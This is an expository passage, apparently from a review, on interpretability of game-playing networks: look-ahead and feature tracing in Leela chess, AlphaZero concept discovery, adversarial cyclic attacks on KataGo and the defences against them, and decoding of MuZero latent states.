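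To find out what overrides it, the researchers looked at which Stockfish scores each layer's moves favour. Late layers put more weight on the player's own king safety and on reducing the opponent's threats. They then found the direction in the activations that most increases such a preference in the final output, and pushed the activations the opposite way. The best results came from reducing the weight on the opponent's threats at layer 13, the second-to-last layer. This raised the share of 10,000 ordinary puzzles solved from 88.6% to 92.4%. With the same kind of push, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. Pushing in random directions helped much less.

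The researchers attribute the forgetting to a learned preference for safe play. This is plausible, but the 71.7% is weaker evidence for it than it seems. The winning move in a puzzle is often a sacrifice, so a push towards aggression should help whether or not the network had already found the solution. With the same push on the ordinary puzzles, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten ones and 34.4% of those that no layer had solved. The gap between these two rates is better evidence for the explanation than either rate alone.

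The override is an error by the standard of Leela's training objective. When the researchers ran the search that produces Leela's training targets on the forgotten puzzles, the correct move received 93.1% of the visits on average and came first in 99.4% of the puzzles. This test was needed because a slow win can be as good as a fast one, as in Hex, so the training targets might have favored the quiet move. A habit that lowers the loss over all positions can raise it in a few, and sound sacrifices are presumably rare in Leela's training games.

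### Taking one decision apart

The experiments on look-ahead change whole squares or whole attention heads. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) work with smaller units in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer*. They trained substitutes for the attention and feed-forward steps of BT4, a newer Leela network. Each substitute approximates the original step as a sum of many features, only a few of which are active on any square. The researchers could then remove or move a single feature and see how the rest of the computation changed.

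Many of these features correspond to chess concepts. Lin and colleagues selected some of them, wrote a rule for each, and measured precision (how often the rule holds when the feature is active) and recall (how often the feature is active when the rule holds). A feature for the opponent's knights scored 100% on both. A feature for enemy pieces that a pawn can capture had 97.0% precision and 86.6% recall, and one for checkmate threats by the opponent's queen had 67.0% precision and 10.0% recall. Low recall may mean that the network divides the concept more finely than the rule does.

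Their main example is a position in which White can give checkmate at once by capturing a pawn on h7 with the queen, protected by a bishop on d3. The network gives the mating move a probability of 28.8%, slightly less than the 35.8% it gives to a pawn capture on g7. The researchers tested three pieces of information that bear on the decision:

- **The bishop protects h7.** Three attention features carry this from d3 to h7. Cutting their connections to d3 lowered the probability of mate from 28.75% to 23.35%. Subtracting twice each feature's contribution lowered it to 0.7%, but that replaces the features with their opposites and goes well beyond removing them.
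- **Black's rook on f7 doesn't protect h7.** One feature marks the squares that an enemy rook covers along its row. It is active on g7, where a black knight blocks the rook, and inactive on h7. When the researchers copied the activation from g7 to h7, the probability of mate fell to 9.32%, and later features for a queen attack on h7 became inactive.
- **White has a pawn on g2.** The pawn plays no part in the mate. But when the researchers removed the feature that detects it, the probability of mate rose to 90.6%, almost the same as the 91.7% they got by taking the pawn off the board.

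The rook experiment comes closest of these studies to directly answering whether the network uses a recognisable concept. The intervention gives the network false information about one square, and the output changes as it should if that information were true. The pawn experiment shows an effect, but the explanation is uncertain. Lin and colleagues suggest that the network overrates defensive considerations, which would fit the preference for safe play. They traced part of the effect to a feature for exchanging queens, but suppressing that feature raised the probability of mate by only 3.62%. If White also wins easily with the pawn capture, preferring it does little harm, and removing the pawn on g2 may just make the alternatives worse.

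Lin and colleagues also compared the 100 most influential features for each of the network's top two moves across many positions. The two sets shared about 13 features, an overlap of 7.05% of all features in either set. In positions where the network strongly preferred one move, the overlap was 1.63%. In those positions, removing a feature changed later features for the same move by 67.1% on average and features for the other move by 1.8%. This fits Cruz's result on two lines of play. The network seems to work out each candidate move largely separately and compare them at the end.

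### Why a network trained to choose moves learns what comes after them

Leela, like AlphaZero, isn't trained to predict the next position. But the interventions show that its network represents parts of future play, such as where a piece will land two moves later and what it will attack from there. This knowledge of the game's dynamics goes beyond a score for the current position.

The network learned to look ahead because it is trained to predict the search's move choices and the game's result. In the knight-sacrifice puzzle, a search would soon find the rook's checkmate and give most of its visits to the knight move. A network that couldn't detect the mate would rate that move poorly because it loses the knight. Anticipating what the search will find lowers the training loss, so training favours look-ahead inside the network, just as it favours counting material.

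This knowledge is suited to choosing moves. It is strongest along the best line of play, weakens further along that line, and is concentrated on the squares where moves land, which the policy head uses to score each move. It is much narrower than a model of the rules, which would predict what follows from any move, good or bad. The puzzles don't show whether Leela also represents the consequences of moves it would never play, because the researchers chose puzzles in which the network finds a single best line.

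### Has any intervention found a concept that the network represents but doesn't use?

None of these studies establishes that a network contains a readable concept it does not use. The closest case is the opponent's replies. In five-move puzzles where every move lands on a different square, Cruz could read the squares of the opponent's moves from Leela with high accuracy. But patching those squares had no significant direct effect on the first move in any type of puzzle where they differed from the squares of the player's own moves.

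There are several reasons to doubt that this is surplus knowledge. Patching can reveal only information that differs between the original and the altered board, so if the opponent's best reply is the same on both, copying the activations changes nothing, however important the reply is. Jenner and colleagues, who had noticed the same null result, suggest that the replies in their puzzles may be too obvious to matter, or that hiding the opponent's best reply doesn't make the player's move look any worse. The information could also be stored on other squares. It would also be strange for the network to compute the player's second move without using the reply that comes before it.

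In forgotten puzzles, the network represents the solution but plays a different move. It still uses the information, since deleting it lowers the probability the network gives the solution. In the full engine, that probability guides the search, which finds most of the forgotten solutions given enough simulations.

Lin and colleagues' features are a better place to look for unused concepts, but their method for tracing a decision misses these because it first keeps only the features whose removal changes the probability of a given move. One natural candidate is a feature that is active on squares of the same colour as the one under the player's own king. It could be useful because a bishop can check the king only from a square of that colour, but a test would be needed to show whether the network uses it.

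Such a test would run into the problem that a network may store a concept in several places. Lin and colleagues found that removing any one of the three features for the bishop on d3 barely changed the output, because the others carry similar information. An experimenter who had found only one of them might have concluded that the network ignores the bishop. A convincing test would also have to measure effects on the value head and, in Leela's case, the head that predicts the length of the game, as well as the policy head. The patching experiments measured only the probability of the best move, so even a genuine null result there would not rule out that the concept helps Leela estimate who is winning.

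## Where do the learned representations and human knowledge part ways?

Probes can't find knowledge that people lack, and a low score, as with the pawn concepts, may reflect a limitation of the probe rather than a gap in what the network learned. Researchers have found better evidence of how the networks' knowledge differs from ours by teaching grandmasters with positions selected using AlphaZero's activations, and by training weak opponents that beat superhuman Go programs by exploiting a single mistake the programs repeatedly make.

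### Finding concepts that nobody has named

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess concepts that AlphaZero has and people may not. The team included McGrath, who led the earlier probing work.

An ordinary probe needs people to label each position. Schut and colleagues instead drew on AlphaZero's activations and its search, and found concept vectors by convex optimisation. One way to set up the optimisation is to take two lines of play from the same position, the one that AlphaZero's search prefers and an inferior one that it considered. The positions along both lines go through the network, which gives their activations at one layer. The concept vector is then a direction $\mathbf{v}$ in the activations that scores the preferred line higher at every step:

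$$\min_{\mathbf{v}} \|\mathbf{v}\|_1 \quad \text{such that} \quad \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{+}_t \ge \mathbf{v}^{\top}\mathbf{z}^{-}_t + 1 \quad \text{for } t = 1,\dots,T$$

Here $\mathbf{z}^{+}_t$ and $\mathbf{z}^{-}_t$ are the activations $t$ moves into the preferred line and the inferior one. Without the margin of 1, the zero vector would satisfy every condition. Minimising $\|\mathbf{v}\|_1$ favours directions that involve few activations, as the probes' sparsity penalty does. The problem is convex, so a solver can find the global optimum.

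Suppose a layer has only three activations. After one move they are (2, 1, 5) in the line the search prefers and (0, 1, 4) in the inferior line, and after two moves they are (3, 0, 2) and (1, 2, 3). The smallest solution is $\mathbf{v} = (0.5, 0, 0)$. The concept is then whatever the first activation measures, because it is higher in the preferred line after both moves.

A real layer has thousands of activations and a line of play has only a few positions, so many directions will satisfy the conditions by chance. Schut and colleagues therefore used two tests to discard candidates.

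The first is teachability, whether a learner can pick up the concept from examples. An earlier AlphaZero checkpoint can serve as the learner. It trains to match the stronger network's move probabilities on positions that strongly illustrate the concept, and is then tested on other positions. If it doesn't improve on those, it has learned nothing general from the examples.

The second is novelty, which a comparison of AlphaZero's games with human games can measure. Positions from both go through the network, and a standard technique called singular value decomposition extracts the patterns that best summarise each set of activations. The novelty score then compares how well each set of patterns can rebuild the concept's direction:

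$$\text{novelty}_k = \min_{\boldsymbol\beta}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\beta_i\mathbf{u}^{\text{human}}_i\Big\|^2-\min_{\boldsymbol\gamma}\Big\|\mathbf{v}-\sum_{i=1}^{k}\gamma_i\mathbf{u}^{\text{AZ}}_i\Big\|^2$$

The $\mathbf{u}_i$ are the patterns, and $k$ is the maximum number of them used in the reconstruction. If the patterns from human games leave a squared error of 0.5 and those from AlphaZero's games leave 0.2, the novelty is 0.3. A positive score means that the patterns from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept better than those from human games.

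Both sets of activations come from AlphaZero's network, so the novelty score measures how rarely human games produce a certain pattern in that network. A high score doesn't show that an idea is new to humans, because a grandmaster could understand it fully and seldom reach a position that calls for it.

### What four grandmasters learned

Schut and colleagues gave four top grandmasters puzzles that illustrate the surviving concepts, and compared the players' performance before and after studying them. The researchers conclude that strong players can learn from knowledge extracted this way.

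A sample of four players can't support a much stronger conclusion. One player's good or bad day could noticeably change the group's result, and a gain between two rounds may only mean that the second set of puzzles was easier. Grandmasters might also improve by getting a general feel for AlphaZero's style, such as learning that the answer is often a quiet move, without grasping the particular concepts. A comparison with grandmasters who studied randomly chosen AlphaZero positions would separate learning the concepts from learning the style.

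These concepts may be new to people, but they are still limited to what winning requires. The method derives them from the moves the search selects, so it is very unlikely to find knowledge irrelevant to choosing a move.

### A mistake that superhuman Go programs make

The evidence that the network lacks some human knowledge comes from Go. Players place stones on a 19 × 19 board, and stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and a group with no liberties is removed from the board. A group that encloses two separate empty spaces, called eyes, is normally permanently safe. Players use the term "life and death" for whether groups will survive.

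KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, learns by self-play much as AlphaZero does. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an opponent solely to beat a fixed version of KataGo. The opponent started with random weights and learned only from its own moves in games against KataGo. During search, it queried KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could query the network freely but had no access to the weights.

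The researchers first trained an opponent that beat KataGo only when KataGo used little or no search, by tempting it to pass while it was behind on points. After they blocked this trick, further training produced another that also worked when KataGo searched more. The opponent gets KataGo to build a ring of stones around a small enemy group, then surrounds the ring from outside and captures it. KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% for most of such a game, and the estimate often collapses only one move before the capture.

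This cyclic attack won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo using 4,096 simulations (also called visits) per move, a setting at which KataGo is far stronger than humans. KataGo still lost 82% of 50 games with a million visits per move, and 72% of 50 with ten million. More search helps KataGo, but ten million visits take over an hour per move on good home hardware.

The attacking program is weak enough at Go that amateurs beat it. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from its games and, without a computer's help, won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot under standard conditions on a public server. The researcher also won after giving the bot a head start of nine stones, an advantage with which a human professional would beat virtually anyone.

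Other programs share KataGo's weakness. Without further training, the attacking program won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman programs trained by self-play. Those rates are low but remarkable for a program that loses to amateurs. People who applied the method by hand have beaten both Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, as well as other programs. Wang and colleagues also cite Timbers and colleagues, who trained opponents against a replica of AlphaZero. Those opponents won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits.

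### How the defences fared

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of its self-play games from positions where the cyclic attack was under way. By May 2023 the original attacker won none of 50 games against a KataGo that used only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further, and it won again with a slightly different ring.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested stronger defences. They trained KataGo through nine rounds in which attacker and defender took turns improving, with 18% of the defender's training games played against the latest attacker. They also trained a new Go program with a vision transformer, which, like Leela's network, can pass information directly between distant parts of the board. KataGo's network is convolutional, like AlphaZero's. The table gives the results of the best new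 attacks and, for comparison, the original attack.

| Program under attack | Attack | Program's visits per move | Attacker's win rate | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | cyclic | 4,096 | 97.3% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2023, trained on cyclic positions | cyclic | 4,096 | 47% | Wang and colleagues |
| KataGo, December 2023, more such training | cyclic | 4,096 | 65% | Tseng and colleagues |
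| KataGo, December 2023 | "gift" | 512 | 91% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo, May 2024 | cyclic | 65,536 | 56% | Tseng and colleagues |
| KataGo after nine rounds of attack and defence | cyclic | 65,536 | 42% | Tseng and colleagues |
| Vision transformer | cyclic | 65,536 | 78% | Tseng and colleagues |

The defences did help. The attacker that won 65% of its games at 4,096 visits won only 27% at 65,536, according to the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. After the nine rounds, a fresh attacker with less than 5% of the defender's training compute won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Each defended program did well against the attacks it had trained on. But the defences did not protect against variants that differ in the size of the ring or the shape of the group inside it. Tseng and colleagues report that people find these variants about equally easy to handle.

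The "gift" attack relies on the superko rule, which forbids repeating an earlier board position, rather than on rings. KataGo gives away two stones expecting to recapture one, but the rule blocks the recapture and the attacker's dead group comes back to life. KataGo's network receives an input that marks moves as illegal under this rule, so the failure isn't due to missing information.

### What causes the mistake with rings?

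David Wu, who created KataGo, proposed an explanation in a comment on the LessWrong post *Go has been un-solved*. He suggested that the network counts a group's liberties by passing running totals from stone to stone, one step per layer. This works if the group branches like a tree, because no total can return to where it began. In a ring, the totals can keep circulating, so the network can count the same liberties again.

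For example, suppose a chain of 12 stones has 3 liberties, and each layer of the network passes a running count of them one stone further along. In an open chain, the count is 3 when it reaches the end. In a ring, the count goes round three times in 36 layers and reaches 9, so a group about to run out of liberties would look safe to the network.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the general idea. He supported it by editing positions to break the ring while leaving the inner group surrounded, after which KataGo no longer misjudged them. He also found that Leela Zero, ELF and MiniGo misjudged rings badly. These tests show that the ring matters, but not that the network counts liberties in the way he describes, and nobody has traced that computation in its activations.

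Wang and colleagues compared the network's activations on positions that differ by a single stone that completes or breaks the ring. The activations were similar up to layer 25, then diverged strongly in a few channels at layer 26 (each channel holds one number per point of the board). Training on cyclic positions changed the same channels in a similar way to breaking the ring. This qualifies Tseng and colleagues' claim that the programs fail to represent cyclic shapes. KataGo's network does respond to whether the ring is closed, but the response leads to the wrong evaluation. An inflated liberty count would produce this pattern, but so would many other errors.

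The vision transformer's results count against the part of Wu's explanation that depends on convolutions. The transformer doesn't have to pass totals along a chain between parts of the board, yet it lost 78% of its games to an attacker adapted to it. It also lost 2.5% of games at 512 visits to the original attacker, which had not been trained against it. Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks aren't the cause, though they allow that a much deeper transformer might do better.

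The other part of Wu's explanation is that large rings are rare. He guesses that rings that aren't already safe for other reasons occur naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, so the network is hardly penalized in training for using a method that fails on them. In a later comment on the post *Beyond the Board*, he added that fights around rings come in an enormous number of kinds, differing in eye size, the liberties on each side and much else. Self-play explores the equally numerous kinds of ordinary fights well enough, but what the network learns there doesn't carry over to rings. His explanation of the gift attack is similar. He found that the network's predictions in those positions don't change when the superko setting does, and he guesses that the network learned to ignore the rule there because it almost never matters in that shape.

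The rarity of large rings can't be the whole explanation, because people rarely see them either. Wu says a notable case arises in top professional play only once every few years. An amateur can still handle rings, because the rule for capturing a group is the same whatever its shape, and a person can count liberties one by one. KataGo's network seems to have learned an approximation of whether a group will live that is accurate for the shapes that come up in self-play.

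KataGo gives much the same value to a safe ring of stones and to one that its opponent is about to capture. This falls short of even the minimum a player needs to know, because a planner may treat two positions as the same only if their values are the same. KataGo knows enough to beat every opponent who plays normal Go, and self-play never tested it against any other kind.

### Does it help to add more targets?

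AlphaZero's value head learns from one label per game, the result. KataGo's network also predicts who will own each point on the board at the end and what the final score will be. In *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (2019), Wu argues that the result is a noisy, binary summary of ownership and score, because a Go player scores one for each point they occupy or surround at the end.

The ownership term in the loss can be written as a cross-entropy, like the policy term:

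$$-\,w\sum_{l}\sum_{p} o(l,p)\,\log \hat{o}(l,p)$$

Here $l$ runs over the points of the board and $p$ over the two players, $o(l,p)$ is 1 if player $p$ ends up owning point $l$, $\hat{o}(l,p)$ is the predicted probability of that, and $w$ is a weight. Suppose a player loses because a group in one corner dies. The result alone labels the whole position as lost, so the network needs many games to learn which feature of the board caused the loss. The ownership labels locate the error in that corner.

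The score head learns from two terms. One rewards giving a high probability to the exact final margin. The other compares cumulative probabilities, so it penalises near misses less than distant ones. If the true margin is 7 points, a network certain of 8 and a network certain of 50 both give no probability to the right answer. But their cumulative curves differ from the true one at 1 and 43 possible scores respectively, so the second term penalises the prediction of 50 points 43 times as much.

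Wu tested the targets in ablation runs, which train the program with a component left out. He reports that the ownership and score targets make learning noticeably more efficient.

This suggests that a network learns the structure of a Go board more slowly from the game's result than from the finer labels. AlphaZero reached superhuman play at Go without those labels, presumably with help from the search's visit shares. The gain in learning efficiency doesn't show whether a network trained without the labels represents territory in the same form, but probing both kinds of network for ownership would.

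KataGo's extra training targets didn't protect it against the cyclic attack. Its network was trained to predict the eventual owner of every point, including the points under its own rings, but it still misjudged them. The ownership labels came from the same self-play games as the results, and those games contained hardly any vulnerable rings. Richer labels help a network learn faster from the positions in its training games, but have little effect on how it handles other positions.

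### How far does self-play decide what the network learns?

KataGo's first defence comes closest to a controlled test, because it changed only the starting positions of some games and kept the architecture, loss and search the same. In a comment on *Go has been un-solved*, Wu reports that after two months with a few tenths of a percent of games starting from rings, the network's move probabilities and values had shifted dramatically in many of these positions and were still improving. The choice of positions therefore has a large effect on what the network gets right.

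The choice of training games isn't the only influence. In the nine rounds of attack and defence, nearly a fifth of the defender's games featured the attack, and the defender still lost to new variants. Training on examples fixed only similar cases. Something about the learner limits how well it generalizes from them, and the experiments don't show whether that is a property of AlphaZero-style training or of neural networks in general. Tseng and colleagues name self-play as the likely remaining cause after ruling out convolutions, but they didn't test this directly by training a strong Go program another way, such as against a varied population of opponents.

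Several independently built Go programs share the weakness with rings, just as McGrath and colleagues' two chess networks developed the same concepts at similar times. In self-play, the opponent plays as the network does, so it rarely punishes errors they share, and training does little to correct them. MuZero depends even more on its own games because it also learns from them what each move does.

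AlphaZero's advantage over grandmasters may have the same source, since some of it probably comes from having played positions that people seldom reach. It is unknown whether its chess network has a blind spot as severe as the Go programs'. Rings of stones have no counterpart in chess, and chess games are shorter and more tactical, which gives search a better chance of catching an error in time.

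## What do MuZero's latent states preserve of the board or the screen?

In the video games that researchers have tested, MuZero's latent state preserves the current screen fairly well, although no term in its loss rewards this. It loses much of this information after a few unrolled steps. Researchers have recovered Go and Gomoku positions from latent states almost perfectly, but this evidence is harder to interpret because they had trained MuZero to make the recovery possible.

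### A car in a valley

*Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021) was the first paper to plot MuZero's latent states. It used MountainCar, a standard test problem in which a weak car has to rock back and forth in a valley until it is fast enough to climb out. The true state consists of two numbers, the car's position and velocity. The representation network $h$ receives both and outputs a latent state of four numbers.

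Those four numbers have less freedom than it seems. MuZero rescales every latent state $s$ to

$$s_{\text{scaled}} = \frac{s-\min(s)}{\max(s)-\min(s)}$$

so a raw output of (2, 5, 3, 1) becomes (0.25, 1, 0.5, 0). One entry is always 0 and another always 1, which leaves two that can vary freely, as many as the true state has.

De Vries and colleagues drew the latent states by reducing their four dimensions to three with principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which a set of points varies most. At the start of training, all latent states lay in nearly the same place, and they spread out as the agent learned. The researchers then marked the true states with vertical stripes and looked at where the stripes ended up in the trained network's latent space. The stripes were still recognizable, though they were curved, stretched in some places and compressed in others. The network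 had largely recovered position and velocity, which were never training targets.

Colouring the points by their estimated value showed that training had warped the latent space, with low-value states at one end and high-value states at the other. A car on the slope with just enough speed to reach the top is about to succeed, while a slightly slower one has to roll back and try again, so the two states have different values even though they are close in position and velocity.

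De Vries and colleagues conclude from MountainCar that MuZero groups states that are dynamically close, meaning that the car can get from one to the other quickly. But this experiment can't distinguish that from grouping by value because, as they note, MountainCar has one starting region and one goal, so states that are close in time also have similar values. Grouping by value is the simpler explanation, since the loss trains the network to predict values.

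Recovering position and velocity doesn't go beyond what the task requires, because both affect how soon the car gets out. *Cost-Driven Representation Learning for Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves a similar result for systems with linear dynamics, random noise and quadratic costs. Its learner predicts only future costs, much as MuZero predicts values. With enough data, the learner recovers the best available estimate of the system's state, up to a change of coordinates. The proof assumes that every part of the state eventually affects the costs, so there is nothing irrelevant to discard. MountainCar's state has no irrelevant part either, so the task can't show whether MuZero would discard one.

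### Unrolled states drift away from encoded ones

De Vries and colleagues also plotted one successful run in latent space in two ways. For one path, they encoded every real state with $h$, and for the other, they encoded only the first state and then applied the dynamics network $g$ repeatedly, using the same actions. The paths would coincide if $g$ reproduced the encodings of the real states, but the unrolled path ran through a completely different region, and this happened repeatedly across experiments.

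The drift is real, because a projection can hide a difference between two points but can't create one. But the unrolled states might still hold the car's position and velocity in a different code. Tian and colleagues show how this can happen and call it coordinate misalignment. If the cost of a latent state $(x, y)$ is $x^2+y^2$, then (3, 4) and (−4, 3) both have cost 25. If the encoder represents a state as (3, 4) and the dynamics network represents it as (−4, 3), the predicted cost is right both times, so training on costs alone won't correct the mismatch. As a remedy, they suggest predicting transitions several steps ahead or aligning the coordinates by some other means. MuZero already trains on several steps, but that did not prevent drift in MountainCar, where the models unrolled three steps in training.

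The unrolled states also remained useful for control. De Vries and colleagues "blindfolded" their agents by showing them the real state only at fixed intervals and letting them rely on $g$ in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar when shown the real state every ten steps. One variant solved it with an interval of 200 steps, the maximum length of an episode, so it needed to see only the starting state. These results come from a single run of each agent.

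That variant had an extra loss term that penalises the distance between an unrolled state and the encoding of the real state. Another variant had a decoder, a network that learns to turn a latent state back into the board or screen (here, the position and velocity), and a loss term that penalises the decoder's errors. Both terms kept the two paths closer together, and the distance penalty had the larger effect. Both sped up learning on MountainCar, although plain MuZero eventually performed just as well. Neither helped on CartPole, where the agent balances a pole on a cart. The drift therefore didn't stop MuZero from playing well, at least on problems this small.

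### Decoded boards and decoded screens

The most detailed study of decoded latent states is by Guei, Ju and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting the Learned Model in MuZero Planning*, who extended it in 2025. They trained MuZero on 9 × 9 Go, on Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row, and on the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. Their networks have two or three residual blocks, far fewer than the 16 in the original MuZero. They attached a decoder and trained everything together on the loss

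$$L = L_{\mu} + \lambda_d L_d + \lambda_c L_c$$

Here $L_\mu$ is MuZero's usual loss. $L_d$ is the difference between the decoded and real observations, for the current position and after each of five unrolled steps. $L_c$ is a consistency loss, which pulls unrolled states towards the encodings of the real ones. For the board games, $\lambda_d$ was 1 and $\lambda_c$ was 0. For Atari, $\lambda_d$ was 25 and $\lambda_c$ was 1.

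For positions from late in self-play, the decoded boards had the stones in the right places. The decoded Atari screens had roughly the right outlines, but the ball was missing from Breakout and the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry. Decoding was worse for positions from early self-play, which no longer come up in the final network's games. Some stones on these boards were blurred and wrong, and some bricks, ghosts and balls were missing from the screens.

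A ball missing from the decoded image is weak evidence that the latent state lacks it. A four-pixel ball covers 0.04% of a 96 × 96 screen, so a decoder that minimises average error can leave it out with almost no increase in error. Anand, Walker and colleagues (2021) point out this problem in *Procedural Generalization by Planning with Self-Supervised World Models*, and their reconstruction loss also penalises the worst pixel.

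Errors grew as the model unrolled further. The decoded Go boards stayed clear for a few steps but were blurry by the twentieth. In Breakout, mistakes in the score, the paddle and the bricks became more common. Guei and colleagues also averaged several kinds of error over 500 games. In Breakout, the errors levelled off after about 100 steps. In Go, they rose and fell from move to move because the model predicted the first player's moves better than the second player's.

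They also projected whole games with principal component analysis. In Go, the decoded boards followed the path of the real ones even when the model unrolled from the first move. In Breakout, the decoded screens followed the real ones only when decoded five steps ahead, the depth the model trained on. The agreement in Go is weaker evidence than the divergence in MountainCar, since a projection that keeps only the largest variations can miss a single misplaced stone.

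Guei and colleagues suggest that decoding works better in board games because boards are visually simpler than Atari screens. Predictability may matter as much. In Go and Gomoku, the dynamics network receives every move as an input, including the opponent's, and the last board and the move determine the next board. In Gomoku, each move just adds one stone. In Ms. Pacman, the ghosts move without any input from the player, so the network has to predict where they go.

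A model can also get most of a board right without understanding the game. Without captures, five moves change only 5 of the 81 points on a 9 × 9 Go board, so copying the starting board gets 94% of the points right. Captures are a better test, because a stone placed at one point then removes stones from others.

### Illegal moves and finished games

Guei and colleagues decoded the nodes of a Gomoku search tree. Nodes that a real game could reach decoded accurately, but impossible ones, where a player had put a stone on an occupied point or moved after the game had ended, decoded into a blur. They take this as a sign that MuZero is unfamiliar with such states. The blur doesn't show whether the network represents the legality of moves, because an impossible position has no correct board for the decoder to learn.

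The values stayed more accurate than the pictures. In one line of the tree, White completed five in a row after Black had already won, and the value continued to favour Black. Across 500 games, values stayed accurate for about ten steps past the end, about twice the five steps that training unrolls, and then got worse. The latent state needs to preserve only the result to keep the value right, much as a perfect player of the heap game can treat a finished game and a lost heap as the same position.

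These impossible nodes become more common as the game nears its end and as the search gets larger, because fewer real moves remain to explore. A search that misevaluated them would often go wrong in the endgame.

### Why inaccurate futures do little harm

Because MuZero's search averages values, errors in those values can cancel. If three successive predictions are off by +0.3, −0.2 and −0.1, their average is right. Guei and colleagues compared averages of 1, 15 and 30 successive values from unrolled states with the corresponding averages from encoded states. In Go, averaging over 15 or 30 steps greatly reduced the error. In Pong it made no difference because the errors were consistently in the same direction, though they stayed within a narrow range.

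In the 2025 version, Guei and colleagues use this to argue that search still converges on the best move if the average error shrinks towards zero. They assume that it does, based on measurements that follow the moves of real games. But a search also averages over moves that neither player would make, where the model has had less training.

Playing strength gives some support to the argument. Guei and colleagues varied the number of simulations per move and compared the results with play at 400 simulations. More simulations made the program stronger at Go and Gomoku. They made no difference in Pong, where the agent already got the best possible score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, scores fell once the search reached thousands of simulations, possibly because errors from unrolling had accumulated. Of the five games, a larger search helped only in Go and Gomoku, where the decoded futures stayed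 most accurate.

### How much did the decoder put there?

The main limit of the study by Guei and colleagues is that they trained the decoder jointly with MuZero. The decoder's errors also updated the representation and dynamics networks, so training pushed the latent states to hold the observation. In the heap game, the remainder is enough to win, but a decoder that had to report the number of objects would force the latent state to hold the full number. Finding that number in the latent state would not show that the game alone had taught the network to keep it.

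Guei and colleagues varied the decoder's weight $\lambda_d$ in Go and Breakout, with and without the consistency loss. The Go figures are Elo ratings, on a scale where a MuZero without a decoder has 1,000. The Breakout figures are average game scores.

| Game | Decoder weight | Strength without consistency loss | Strength with consistency loss | Decoded observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Go | 0.1 | 1,131 | 965 | clear, with some misplaced stones |
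| Go | 0.5 | 919 | 1,035 | clear, with some misplaced stones |
| Go | 1 | 1,089 | 977 | clear |
| Go | 2 | 947 | 1,040 | clear |
| Breakout | 1 | 351 | 384 | mostly wrong |
| Breakout | 15 | 351 | 382 | mostly wrong |
| Breakout | 25 | 331 | 359 | much better |
| Breakout | 35 | 367 | 359 | much better |

In Breakout, the agents with low decoder weights played about as well as those with high weights, although their decoded screens were mostly wrong. Good play therefore does not require a readable screen, and the decoder's influence on the latent state probably accounts for much of what Guei and colleagues could read at a weight of 25. The consistency loss also made the screens clearer. Low weights may also have produced wrong screens by slowing the decoder's own learning, in which case the latent state could contain the screen even though the decoder had not learned to reconstruct it.

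In Go, even a decoder loss weight of 0.1 gave clear boards. The misplaced stones appeared in a ko, where players could recapture single stones back and forth forever if the rules allowed it. A Go network might plausibly keep the board without any decoder loss, but the lowest weight at which Guei and colleagues decoded boards is 0.1, and even a small weight can be enough when the latent state has plenty of room.

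The decoder did not consistently help or harm playing strength. MuZero was rated 1,089 in Go and 1,049 in Gomoku with the decoder, compared with 1,000 without it. In Ms. Pacman it scored 4,529 with the decoder and 3,733 without, but it did slightly worse with the decoder in Breakout (359 against 383) and Pong (19.65 against 20.07). The gain in Go corresponds to an expected score of about 62% against the version without a decoder, but it could easily be chance, because the Go ratings in the table differ by as much as 212 points with no clear trend. In the Atari games, the version without a decoder wasn't plain MuZero, because it kept the consistency loss.

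*On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020) had reported a similar result. Adding a reconstruction loss to MuZero left its performance relatively unchanged, though it usually started improving sooner. Schrittwieser and colleagues had feared that reconstruction would use up capacity, but any such effect was too small to notice in these tests.

### Decoders fitted without changing MuZero

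Anand and colleagues at DeepMind ran a cleaner test on two video games, Chaser and Climber, from Procgen, a collection of games that generate new levels automatically. They attached a decoder to an ordinary MuZero and put a stop-gradient between them, so that the decoder's errors couldn't change the latent states. They then compared the decoded screens with those from a MuZero trained with a reconstruction loss.

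In Chaser, the ordinary MuZero's latent state gave the precise position of the player's character at the current step but not after five unrolled steps. The MuZero trained with the reconstruction loss could still predict it several steps ahead. Anand and colleagues found this somewhat surprising, because a value-equivalent model should keep whatever the task needs, and the character's position surely matters in Chaser.

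The agents' scores suggest that the lost detail would have been useful. On levels they hadn't trained on, plain MuZero averaged a normalised score of 0.50, and MuZero with the reconstruction loss averaged 0.57. Two other extra losses, which train the model to predict its own future representations or to recognise which screen comes next, raised the average to 0.64 and 0.63. In these games, the unrolled latent states probably contain less than good play requires. The decoding evidence is thin, however, because the researchers judged it by eye from example images of two games.

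Ye, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data*, found the same pattern in Atari. Their EfficientZero is a version of MuZero that learns from about two hours of play and includes a consistency loss. They trained it with and without this loss, froze the weights, and fitted a decoder to each network. Both networks' encodings of the current screen decoded well, but unrolled states decoded into recognisable screens only in the network trained with the loss. Removing the loss also lowered the average score relative to humans from 1.94 to 0.88, although EfficientZero without it still differs from plain MuZero in two other ways.

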